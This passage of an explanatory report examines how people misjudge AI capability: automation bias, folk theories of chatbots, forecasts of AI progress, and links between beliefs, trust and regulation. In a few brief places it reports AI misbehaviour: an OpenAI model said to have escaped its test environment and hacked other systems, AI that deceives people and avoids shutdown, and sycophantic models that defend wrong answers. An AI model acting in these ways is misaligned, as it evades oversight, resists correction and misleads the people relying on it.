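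These figures do not show how often people who use AI for legal work fail to check it. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, and their number has probably grown too. Courts and researchers may also have become better at spotting invented citations. On the other hand, the database misses many cases. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. It also cannot include fake citations that nobody has noticed.

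The count does show that over-reliance happens outside laboratories, in a setting where mistakes can be embarrassing and expensive. Specialised software reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%.

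### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about whether people like taking advice from machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in experiments that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it in place of a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people making numerical estimates gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

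The main difference is whether people had watched the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants generally had not. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not seen the algorithm perform were also much more willing to use it. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experts, who gave the algorithm less weight and were less accurate as a result.

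People might over-rely on chatbots even if visible mistakes put them off, partly because a mistake puts people off only if they notice it. The car buyers misled by GPT-3.5 seem not to have noticed. When Jones, Wong and colleagues told people the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that always defended wrong answers became less than half as persuasive.

This explanation fits Skitka's students less well, because they knew the aid made mistakes and even overestimated how many. But they were making quick decisions while doing another task, whereas Dietvorst's participants had time to consider which forecaster to use. The same person might refuse to adopt an AI system after hearing about its mistakes, then follow its suggestions too readily once an employer requires them to use it.

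### Overrating one's own work

People may also misjudge how well they have done with AI's help. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people solved logic problems from the US law school admission test. Half used ChatGPT. Everyone estimated their own performance, with extra pay for accurate estimates. ChatGPT users did better than the others, but they overestimated how well they had done. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI overestimated the most.

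This error is separate from automation bias because it concerns the user's view of finished work, but the two probably have a common cause. Most participants prompted ChatGPT only once per question, often pasting the question in and accepting the reply, so they had little basis for judging either the reply or their own score.

Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, describe another mistake, in which people treat work done with an LLM as evidence of what they could do alone. Someone who uses a chatbot to write an excellent letter in Spanish might conclude that their own Spanish is good. This mistake doesn't require any error by the AI, since the letter could be perfect. Kim, Yu and Yi expect fluent output to encourage the mistake, but their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. The Aalto experiments don't test it either, because participants estimated how well they had done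 with ChatGPT, not how well they would do without it.

### Making people slow down

Warnings and extra supervision have a mixed record. In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor adding a second crew member affected errors of either kind. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction lowered the average to 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance, and teaching them about automation bias itself lowered it to 2.59.

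None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. That matters for rules that rely on awareness, such as the European Union's requirement that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. A person who knows about the bias can stop and question an instruction on the screen, but when the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts them to stop. Relatedly, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) think the word "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures when the errors have other causes.

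*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, so it may help to make answers easier to check or to show people where to look.

Spatharioti and colleagues tried the second approach with 120 people and a tool built on GPT-3. The tool marked a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On a comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting. When the tool also marked more probable numbers in green, 58% chose correctly. Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. But the researchers had arranged the task so that the wrong numbers usually came with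 low probabilities. If a model gave a wrong number a high probability, the tool would not mark it in red, and a green mark might make it more convincing.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. One required people to make their own decision first, one made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and one showed the suggestion only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so companies have a commercial reason to leave them out, as they do with first-person expressions of doubt.

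A doctor who settles on a diagnosis before seeing the AI's might dismiss a better one, replacing over-reliance with under-reliance. The medical trial that Lin describes suggests that this need not happen, since accuracy rose when the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately and the AI then combined their views. But the improvement may have come partly from combining the views, not just from having the doctor decide first.

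The user's first answer can also influence the chatbot. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis may steer the model towards it and then take the model's agreement as confirmation. It suggests starting with a neutral question and recording both opinions before sharing either, although nobody has yet tested these safeguards. A traveller who wants a second opinion would do better to write down her guess and ask "What are the insurance rules for a UK resident visiting Spain?" than to ask "I have to buy insurance, don't I?"

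## What the public believes AI can do

Experiments show how a sample of people judge one system on one kind of task, so researchers need surveys to learn what a whole population believes about AI. Survey results depend partly on what respondents take "AI" to mean.

### What people count as AI

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for its report *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). For the first time, Pew asked, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" People answered in their own words, and 29% mentioned chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or LLMs. No other category exceeded 4%.

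Most people don't seem to think of the AI inside other products. A late 2024 Gallup and Telescope study, cited by Brookings, found that about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features, such as a virtual assistant, each week, but only 36% realised these products used AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that many people in Pew's surveys used smartwatches or smart speakers with AI features without identifying them as AI.

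When a pollster asks what AI can do, one person may picture ChatGPT and another a killer robot. People most often think of chatbots, so conversation has a large influence on opinions about AI in general. But 51% of the adults in Pew's survey did not use chatbots, and their beliefs about AI must come mainly from elsewhere, such as the news, films and other people. Among all adults, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, although Pew changed the question slightly in between.

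### Folk theories of how chatbots work

People who use a system without knowing how it works often rely on a folk theory, their own simplified explanation of it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of undergraduates who pictured the internet as a huge store of information and had no sense of the infrastructure behind it.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked 2,301 US adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, sets out the results:

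| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The second answer is correct. Random guessing would have given each answer about 25%, so people did hardly better than chance at finding it. But they were not choosing at random, because nearly half picked the same wrong answer, the database. The shares add up to 100%, so people with no idea seem to have had to choose something, and a database may have sounded the most sensible.

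The belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database is an understandable mistake. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that people mainly use chatbots to search for information, as they would a search engine. Some chatbots do search the web before they reply, but they still compose the answer themselves, and it may not match anything they found.

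Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could both overrate and underrate it. They would put too much trust in a precise answer, such as a person's birthday, because a database with no record of the date would return nothing, whereas an LLM may make one up. They would also expect too little of a chatbot on new problems, because a database can't prove a theorem that nobody has proved before.

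People who know the right answer to Searchlight's question can also misjudge what AI can do. A person who knows that chatbots predict the next word might conclude that they can only produce plausible nonsense, even though the models that helped prove famous theorems also generate text one token at a time.

For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India. CNTI found that the interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking" and "reading". Their word choice is weak evidence that they believed a chatbot has a mind, because people also say that a phone "thinks" it is in another time zone while knowing that it doesn't think.

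A person's folk theory can also affect what they learn from a chatbot's mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react to nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science and heavy users of LLMs treated such replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to reply that way. They found this uncanny, and it made them more afraid of AI in general. A malfunction could therefore lead some people to think less of a system's abilities and others to think it has a will of its own.

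### Why most polls cannot settle the matter

Most polls on AI ask about people's hopes, worries or trust, so nobody can mark the answers right or wrong. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in 2026 what impact they expected AI to have in seven areas. While 57% expected a positive impact on medical research, only 22% expected one on the creative arts and 19% on the economy.

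These answers are weak evidence of how capable people think AI is. Suppose one person expects AI to harm the economy because they think it will do most office jobs better than people, and another expects harm because they think companies are wasting billions on a technology that doesn't work. Both would give Annenberg the same answer, although their beliefs about AI's abilities are nearly opposite. The same problem affects Pew's finding, reported by Tech Newsday, that 40% of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expect a positive one.

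Survey questions about trust come closer to measuring beliefs about capability. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 63 to 70% of people trusted the accuracy of information from LLMs at least somewhat, depending on whether the topic was public services, elections, climate change, health or legal matters. But "at least somewhat" doesn't specify a level of accuracy. Someone could reasonably give that answer about a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and perhaps about one that is right 75% of the time. Accuracy also varies between chatbots and questions, so there is no single correct level of trust to compare the answers with.

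To find out whether people are right about what AI can do, researchers need to name a system, describe a set of tasks, ask people what share of them the system will complete, and then run the system on those tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux did this with ChatGPT and school maths problems. People's average estimate was nearly correct, but it hid errors in their estimates for easy and hard problems. A national survey could use the same method with a more varied set of tasks, though its results might be out of date within months.

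### Public forecasts and what happened

Forecasts are a partial substitute, because they can eventually be checked against events. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It compares the forecasts of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may follow the news more closely than the average American. The institute does weight their answers to match the national population.

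*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The figures below are medians, except those for rapid progress, which are averages.

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
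| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles in 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| The same share in 2040 | 15% | 25% |
| Chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 | 26% | 23% |

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of 68 forecasts and more in 21%, with no significant difference in the rest. The two groups' forecasts still overlapped a great deal. When a randomly chosen expert and a randomly chosen member of the public disagreed, the expert would expect faster progress only about 58% of the time.

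The public assigned 26% to rapid progress and experts assigned 23%, which seems to contradict the other results. The rapid scenario was extreme, with AI writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outperforming any human software engineer. The public's higher figure could reflect uncertainty more than high expectations, because people had to divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress. Someone with no idea might give each about a third, and the public's figure is closer to that than the experts' is.

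The public's forecasts can be compared with results most clearly on FrontierMath, a test whose typical problem might take a PhD student in mathematics several days. When Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, gave 23 of the problems to teams of strong maths undergraduates and subject experts, the average team solved 19% in four and a half hours. The best AI score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The public's median forecast was 50% by the end of 2030, more than four years later. Only 6% of the public, and 23% of the experts, had expected a score of 90% or more by then.

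Experts predicted one of the biggest surprises no better than the public did. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts had given a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by the end of 2027, and the public's estimate was similar. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

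Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that the public and superforecasters had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The pattern was similar in programming. Todd himself forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult coding problems, would be 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast from the public, superforecasters and experts, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

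The record is more mixed outside these tests. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the people who volunteered forecasts for 2025 were, as a group, about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue. These volunteers probably know more about AI than most people. Todd's examples come largely from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, so they may exaggerate how far people have underestimated AI overall.

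In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity, including risks from AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Yet both were substantially more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions also covered subjects such as climate technology, so the result does not show how accurate the public was on AI alone.

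### Why forecasts were too low

Someone who knows exactly what today's AI can do may still make a forecast that is too low because they expect it to improve slowly. Participants in the expert panel often saw recent figures before they answered. For example, they saw an estimate that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, which economists later revised to 4.1%. Some of the error in such forecasts may therefore come from a starting figure that was too low.

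Todd suggests two reasons why forecasters underestimated progress. AI began improving faster in 2024, and forecasters could not tell whether the faster trend would last. They also tended to think in equal steps when progress was closer to repeated doubling. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds 2 points every six months will expect 10% after another 18 months. If the score instead doubles every six months, it will reach 32%. Doubling cannot continue up to 100%, but someone who expects equal steps will miss most of the rise.

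Neither reason depends on how well chatbots talk, and both apply to superforecasters and AI researchers as well as to casual chatbot users. Low public forecasts are therefore good evidence that people underestimated the pace of AI progress, but weak evidence that conversation misled them.

### Does conversation hide progress?

Some observers argue that people who only chat with AI have missed how much it has improved. AI was already good at everyday conversation by 2024, so later models had little room to seem better at it. Since then, AI has become far better at programming and mathematics, which most people never use a chatbot for.

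As an invented example, suppose a new model answers 97% of everyday questions well, up from 92%, and completes 60% of day-long programming tasks, up from 5%. Someone who asks ten everyday questions a week will get about three bad answers every ten weeks instead of about eight. They could easily miss that improvement, especially if they don't check the answers. A programmer who delegates ten day-long tasks will get about six completed instead of zero or one.

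In a social media post in April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described a growing gap between two groups. The Decoder summarises the first as people who tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. The second group uses the latest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, in tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Karpathy based this on reactions he saw online, not on a survey.

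In the post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy gives two reasons why AI has improved so much at programming. Developers can automatically check whether a program passes its tests, so they can reward a model for success many times in training, whereas judging whether an essay is good is much harder. Programming is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, adds that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its best text service. When asked, the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, two years before Willison's post. Many people would expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, people also rated an LLM's information as more accurate when it was spoken. Voice mode could therefore make its own answers seem more reliable than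 they are and AI as a whole seem less advanced than it is.

Everyday chat has kept improving in at least some ways. For example, chatbots answered questions about the news better in the European Broadcasting Union's study than in earlier BBC work. But only one or two fewer answers in ten had a significant problem, and readers would have to spot the problems to notice the change. FrontierMath scores rose far more, from 29% to 94% in about 13 months. It's plausible that ordinary users would miss much of the improvement in both areas, though for different reasons.

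*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides the clearest sign that the public has missed something. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked the same people how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10 where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

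The public's answers barely changed, which could be because conversation hides progress, or simply because most people do not follow AI news closely. In addition, the scale measures importance to society, and a person could think that AI had become far more capable without expecting it to change society more.

### Free versions, old impressions and memorable blunders

Karpathy's post combines the argument about conversation with several rival explanations. One is that people use free versions, which may run on weaker models. If so, their opinion may be accurate about the product they use and wrong only about AI in general. Another is that they tried a chatbot a year or two ago and have not updated their view. A third is that they remember its blunders. Karpathy mentions viral videos of the voice mode failing simple questions, which people share because the failures are funny, not because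 they are typical. Vafa and colleagues found that a wrong answer changed people's beliefs about an LLM more often than a right one did, which suggests that blunders would have a strong effect.

Each explanation implies a different remedy. If free versions are the problem, letting people use the best model for ordinary chat should raise their estimates of what AI can do. If old impressions are the problem, any recent model should help. If memorable blunders are the problem, people would need to see how often AI fails as well as how badly. But if progress is hard to see in conversation, even months of chatting with the best model would make little difference, and people would have to watch it write a program or solve a hard problem.

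Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group would use the best model for everyday chat, another would watch the same model do long technical tasks, and a third would do neither. Everyone would then estimate the model's success rate on a fixed list of tasks. Without such an experiment, researchers can't say how much each explanation contributes. Explanations that depend on having used a chatbot can't directly account for the beliefs of the half of American adults who don't use one, though non-users can still see chatbots' blunders in videos and the news.

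### Does experience make beliefs more accurate?

Using chatbots does not seem to teach people how they work. In Searchlight's survey, 27% of regular AI users chose the correct explanation, compared with 28% of all adults, and 44% chose the database explanation, compared with 45%. Regular users probably differ from other people in age and education, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of experience.

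Practice does not reliably improve predictions of what AI will do, either. In He and colleagues' study, regular users of AI were no better than others at predicting GPT-4o's choices. In the Aalto University experiments, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT the most. Experience may still make people more confident. In Pew's survey, 18% of adults (more than a third of chatbot users) were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, while 8% (about a sixth of users) had little or no confidence.

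Some kinds of experience do help people judge AI. The heavy users in Rapp and colleagues' study recognised a nonsensical reply as an error, which is more accurate than thinking it was deliberate. People in Jones, Wong and colleagues' experiment became much better at telling a reliable assistant from an unreliable one when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. A programmer gets similar feedback whenever a program runs or crashes, but someone who asks a chatbot about history may never find out that its answer was wrong.

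Even good feedback only covers the tasks a person tries. A traveller who asks her chatbot about visas every month, and finds out at the border whether it was right, may learn to judge its visa advice well, but she still won't know whether it could rewrite the airline's booking software.

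## Effects on trust, demands for oversight and policy

The argument from fluency to policy ends with the claim that mistaken beliefs about AI shape trust, oversight and law. This would happen in four steps: beliefs about what AI can do change how far people trust it, trust changes how much regulation they want, public opinion puts pressure on lawmakers, and lawmakers respond with rules. The effect can shrink quickly along the way. If each step passed on half of a change (an invented figure), only about 6% of it would reach the law. People can also skip a step, for example by wanting rules for a technology because they think it is powerful, whether or not they trust it.

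"Oversight" has two meanings here. Human oversight is a person's checking and correcting of an AI system's output while it is in use. Demand for oversight is public support for rules, testing or supervision of AI by governments or other outside bodies. One mistaken belief can reduce the first and increase the second:

| Belief | Possible effect on a user | Possible effect on a voter |
|---|---|---|
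| Overrates AI | Buys insurance on a chatbot's word without looking up the rule | Wants a tax on household robots because she thinks they can already replace cleaners |
| Underrates AI | Spends an hour redoing a translation that was already correct | Opposes safety tests for AI models because she thinks they can only chat |

Misjudging AI could make voters either more or less likely to support regulation. Someone who overrates the accuracy of medical chatbots may see no need to regulate them, while someone who underrates it may want to ban them from hospitals. People may want rules because they think AI is powerful or because they think it is unreliable, so knowing that a person is wrong about AI doesn't tell us how they will vote.

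### From belief to trust

The evidence for the first link is partly experimental, as in Cohn and colleagues' test of a spoken voice, and partly correlational, as in Colombatto and colleagues' study of people who thought an LLM intelligent. Trust also varies with the task. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adults how much they trusted AI to do four things:

| Task | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all |
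|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% | 45% |
| Create original ideas | 38% | 52% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% |
| Make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% |

About twice as many people trusted AI to get facts right as trusted it to make ethical decisions. This suggests that fluent answers do not simply make AI seem good at everything.

People can also become more doubtful of a chatbot's answers without trusting chatbots less overall. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested an extension that shows people reminders about risk during chatbot conversations. Participants became less inclined to think the answers were correct, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. Two of the five people whose trust rating rose also said they had become more cautious. This combination is reasonable, because someone who has learned when to check a chatbot may feel safer using it.

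### From trust to support for regulation

Survey results differ on whether people who trust AI want less regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a national US survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies and AI technology were less likely to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced systems, while people who saw more risk were more likely to support them. But in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", and a person who trusts AI companies can agree with that while opposing a ban.

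In both surveys, people who saw AI as risky wanted more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI, which is evidence against the idea that people want rules for AI because they know little about it.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports a similar pattern in the United States. People who scored high on AI knowledge were more likely to see the risks of advanced AI as good reasons not to develop it. However, a high score partly reflects a belief that AI has alarming abilities, because the score depended in part on whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. The result is therefore weak evidence about knowledge of AI in general, but it suggests that people who credit AI with such abilities see more reason for restraint.

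All of these results are correlational. People who already dislike AI might both see more risk in it and want more rules, without one causing the other.

### Experiments on beliefs and regulation

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about AI cause support for regulation by changing those beliefs in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. Some read that Corion sets its own goals and acts independently, while others read that it cannot even turn itself on. The researchers also varied whether Corion could feel anything. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI.

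In the first experiment, describing Corion as independent raised its average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100. It also raised the perceived harmfulness of AI by 0.28 standard deviations, but did not significantly raise support for bans. Two later experiments had the same pattern of results. Describing Corion as having feelings raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and did not change it in a third.

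These results are weaker evidence against the link than they seem. In the first experiment, perceived harm and support for bans correlated at 0.51. If that correlation arose entirely because perceived harm increases support, raising perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations should raise support by about 0.51 × 0.28, or 0.14. The measured increase was 0.12, close to the prediction, but with only 254 participants it could easily be due to chance. In the largest experiment, support for bans did not change, but the predicted increase was only about 0.06, which might go undetected even with 1,451 participants. The bans were also drastic. One was a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. A belief that does not change support for such a ban might still change support for safety tests.

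Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether expecting AI to replace workers sooner changes people's policy preferences. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their experiment with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Shorter timelines generally did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change their policy preferences.

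The forecasts may have failed to change policy preferences because they barely changed people's expectations. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants did not meaningfully revise when they expected jobs to disappear. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased their worry about losing work, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. The experiment ran in March 2024, when 2026 may have sounded absurdly early. Someone who has since seen AI prove famous theorems might take a short timeline more seriously, but nobody has shown how that would affect their policy preferences.

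Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan for an experiment that would show 1,500 people videos about technology either replacing workers or making them more productive, then measure their support for AI regulation. This would test beliefs about how AI affects jobs, which are related to beliefs about its capability but not the same. For example, two people can agree that AI writes excellent software but disagree about whether programmers will lose work.

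### Wide use, low trust and strong support for rules

Americans in 2026 use AI often but don't trust it much, and they want more regulation. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 36% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 65% of people in the Annenberg survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much.

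Young people show most clearly that people can use AI without approving of it. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) describes a Gallup poll of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29. About half used AI daily or weekly, yet between 2025 and 2026 the share who felt excited about it fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. A Gallup researcher attributed the anger to worse prospects for entry-level workers.

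People may be thinking of different things when they judge AI as users and as citizens. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been considering. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven did not assign people what to consider, so their existing opinions may have determined what they thought about. But the result suggests a simple explanation for the 2026 pattern. Without being mistaken, a person can find a chatbot useful for writing letters, know that it makes mistakes, and still want the government to test powerful models.

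British opinion is similarly mixed. Enock and Margetts found that 77% of people felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about their risks, so at least 47% must have felt both.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap roughly four times as large as for either of the other two differences. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. The researchers randomized the proposals but not these beliefs, so the link between the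 beliefs and the preference is only correlational.

Poll results also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. But only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. Reporting only the 63% figure would therefore badly mislead readers about what voters want.

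### Jobs, children and data centres

Public pressure for rules may have little to do with conversation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, had the least potential in every demographic group.

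The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to record their reactions to messages. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), concludes that the most effective case for safety rules starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. The case then moves to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to possible catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but the result agrees with the larger message test.

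Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are a separate source of opposition. People can oppose them over electricity bills, whatever they believe about whether chatbots understand what they write. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs, according to The Brighter Side of News.

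Some of the opposition to data centres is about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules. When the alternative included safety requirements, transparency rules and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38%. So about a third of the ban's supporters seem to have been objecting to the lack of rules.

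Worry about jobs depends on beliefs about capability, since someone who expects AI to take their job must think that it can do at least part of the work, or that their employer believes it can. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. Fluent conversation could contribute to that worry, but so could seeing a colleague use AI to write software, and the polls don't show how much each contributes.

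Concern for children's safety can lead people to demand rules for chatbots even if nobody overrates what chatbots can do. A chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a friend may be dangerous because it converses well, and parents who worry about this are responding to a real property of the product.

### From public opinion to law

The evidence for the last two links is thinner. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tracked how the US public and federal policymakers discussed AI over time. The public's attention to AI tended to change before policymakers' attention did. But the public seemed to influence policymakers only when it discussed the economics of AI, not its ethics. Because this evidence is about timing, a news event that reached the public before politicians could produce the same pattern. The study also covers what policymakers discussed, not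 what they enacted.

LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a field experiment in which a civil society organisation emailed state legislators about AI. Some emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, others contained expert information, and others only introduced the organisation. Stories increased engagement, such as opening a fact sheet or signing up for a webinar, by 30% compared with the introduction alone, and worked as well as expert information. The experiment shows that a vivid example can get a legislator's attention, whether or not it is typical of what AI does.

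Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that support for AI regulation among local policymakers rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots may have changed officials' minds, but the timing fits several other explanations equally well, including the extensive news coverage and warnings from AI researchers that followed.

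Strong public support does not guarantee a law. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the US approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, is the furthest from what people in their survey wanted, including Americans. They also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. If lawmakers mostly know people like that, they may underestimate the demand for safety rules, although nobody has tested this. No experiment or statistical study described here traces a law to a mistaken public belief about what AI can do.

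### Laws that assume people misjudge AI

Some laws directly address the mistake of relying too much on AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people in charge must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, and to override or stop the system. The article does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

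Article 14 does not yet bind those systems. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment tools, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

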